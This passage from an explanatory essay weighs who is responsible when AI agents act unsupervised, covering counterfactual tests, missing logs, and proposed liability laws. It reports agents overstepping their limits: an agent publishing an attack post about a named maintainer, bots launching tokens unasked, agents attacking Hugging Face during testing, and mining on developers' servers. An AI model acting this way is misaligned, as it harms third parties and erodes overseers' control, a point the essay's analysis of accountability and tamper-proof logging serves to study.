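| under a different prompt? | Probably, since the request was explicit | Less likely without Higher's values | Less likely with a milder personality file |
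| with a different model? | Probably | Very unlikely | Unknown |

The first two columns agree with the Luminous trace, in which the launch came from naaate and the name from Aether. The thirteen later tokens complicate this a little, since they show that the two bots could launch tokens without a request. But by then the bots were well into an argument with each other and had already launched one token together, so the later tokens don't show that Aether would have launched anything at 22:10 if naaate had stayed offline.

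In the MJ Rathbun case, it matters that the test counts only human messages that request or approve the action. The agent would have had no reason to attack Shambaugh without his note closing the pull request, but the note shouldn't count because he didn't ask for the attack.

The second row also has to specify which prompt to compare against. Researchers could try a milder personality file, or they could remove the instruction to blog about people on GitHub. Removing that instruction might have prevented the post even with "Don't stand down" in place.

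An action that persists through all three changes doesn't necessarily reflect a goal of the agent's own. AI companies train their models on similar text, so the models can share habits, and some situations have an obvious response that almost any model would give. To detect a goal, researchers would have to change the situation too, as in the test suggested for ROME.

Outsiders seldom have the records for any of this.

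| Record | What it would show | Luminous | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from people | Whether anyone asked for the action | Public posts | Operator's private messages unpublished |
| Full prompt for each model call | What the model had read | Apparently unpublished | One version of the personality file |
| Edit history of files and notes | Who wrote each instruction, and when | Apparently unpublished | Unpublished |
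| Log of tool calls and approvals | Which steps the agent took and who allowed them | Posts and blockchain records | GitHub activity and the agent's own account |
| Model, version and settings | What to rerun | Only the companies behind the models | Undisclosed |

The full prompt has to include any summary the framework made of earlier conversation, because of cases like Summer Yue's inbox.

The framework's code could also show whether a post needed approval, though not whether the operator sent a message that night. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, without running the agent. This is cheaper and safer than a live test, but Feng and colleagues object that code alone doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact.

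AI companies can't always fill gaps in the record of what an agent did. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to tell which requests from a customer's agent belong to the same session, so the operator or the framework has to keep the logs, preferably somewhere the agent can't edit them.

Companies also publish little about the agents they sell. Staufer and colleagues looked for 240 pieces of safety-related information across the 30 products they studied and found nothing public for 135 of the 240. Most of the products don't disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI, which makes it harder to know that there is an agent to trace.

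### Who answers for an unsupervised agent

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision. If they are right, an operator who cites an agent's autonomy is citing a decision that someone made. For MJ Rathbun's operator, that decision was the instruction to respond without asking. The less a person supervises each step, the more the outcome depends on the permissions they chose beforehand.

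This doesn't require a human to approve everything. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people need to be able to intervene. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument will make sense to anyone who has clicked through a hundred approval requests. Agents publish posts about named people far less often than they run commands, though, so reviewing those posts would have taken MJ Rathbun's operator very little effort.

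The model's developer is less directly involved in the harm. It can't foresee every personality file and may see only a fragment of what an agent is doing. But only the developer can change the model's training, and it is best placed to test for dangerous tendencies before release. It makes sense to hold operators responsible for permissions and supervision, and developers for tendencies they could have found and reduced. When both contributed to the harm, both remain responsible.

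Several proposals would make developers easier to sue. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would do this for third parties (people who weren't using the AI). In Europe, the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents with agents. Part of that debate concerns harm during testing, before a product is on sale, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

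The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted template bills for US states. One covers catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models and would compensate victims without their "proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". Under such a law, a developer couldn't avoid liability by showing that the agent had acted alone.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Editing a personality file probably wouldn't count as such a change, since frameworks such as OpenClaw are designed for people to edit it. The bill would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. A victim could then generally recover the full amount from any one of them, which would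 help someone like Shambaugh, who doesn't know the operator's name. Each party's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm, which courts could find hard to calculate because a single incident may have required both the model and the framework.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is the broadest current US proposal. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of it on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

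The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. On 4 December 2026 they described the act as a discussion draft, so it isn't law and its wording could change.

Which cases the clause covers depends largely on how the final text defines "unintended". The attack on Hugging Face looks like a clear example if the clause covers models in testing. ROME's mining mostly used its own developers' servers, so it may have had no third-party victim. The Luminous launch was what naaate had asked for. MJ Rathbun is the hard case, because the model's developer presumably didn't intend the attack, while the operator had told the agent to push back and publish without asking. If only the developer's intentions count, the developer could be liable for behaviour that the operator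 encouraged in a file. If the operator's intentions count too, lawyers will argue over whether "Don't stand down" was an instruction to do what the agent did. Hashim and colleagues add that most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.
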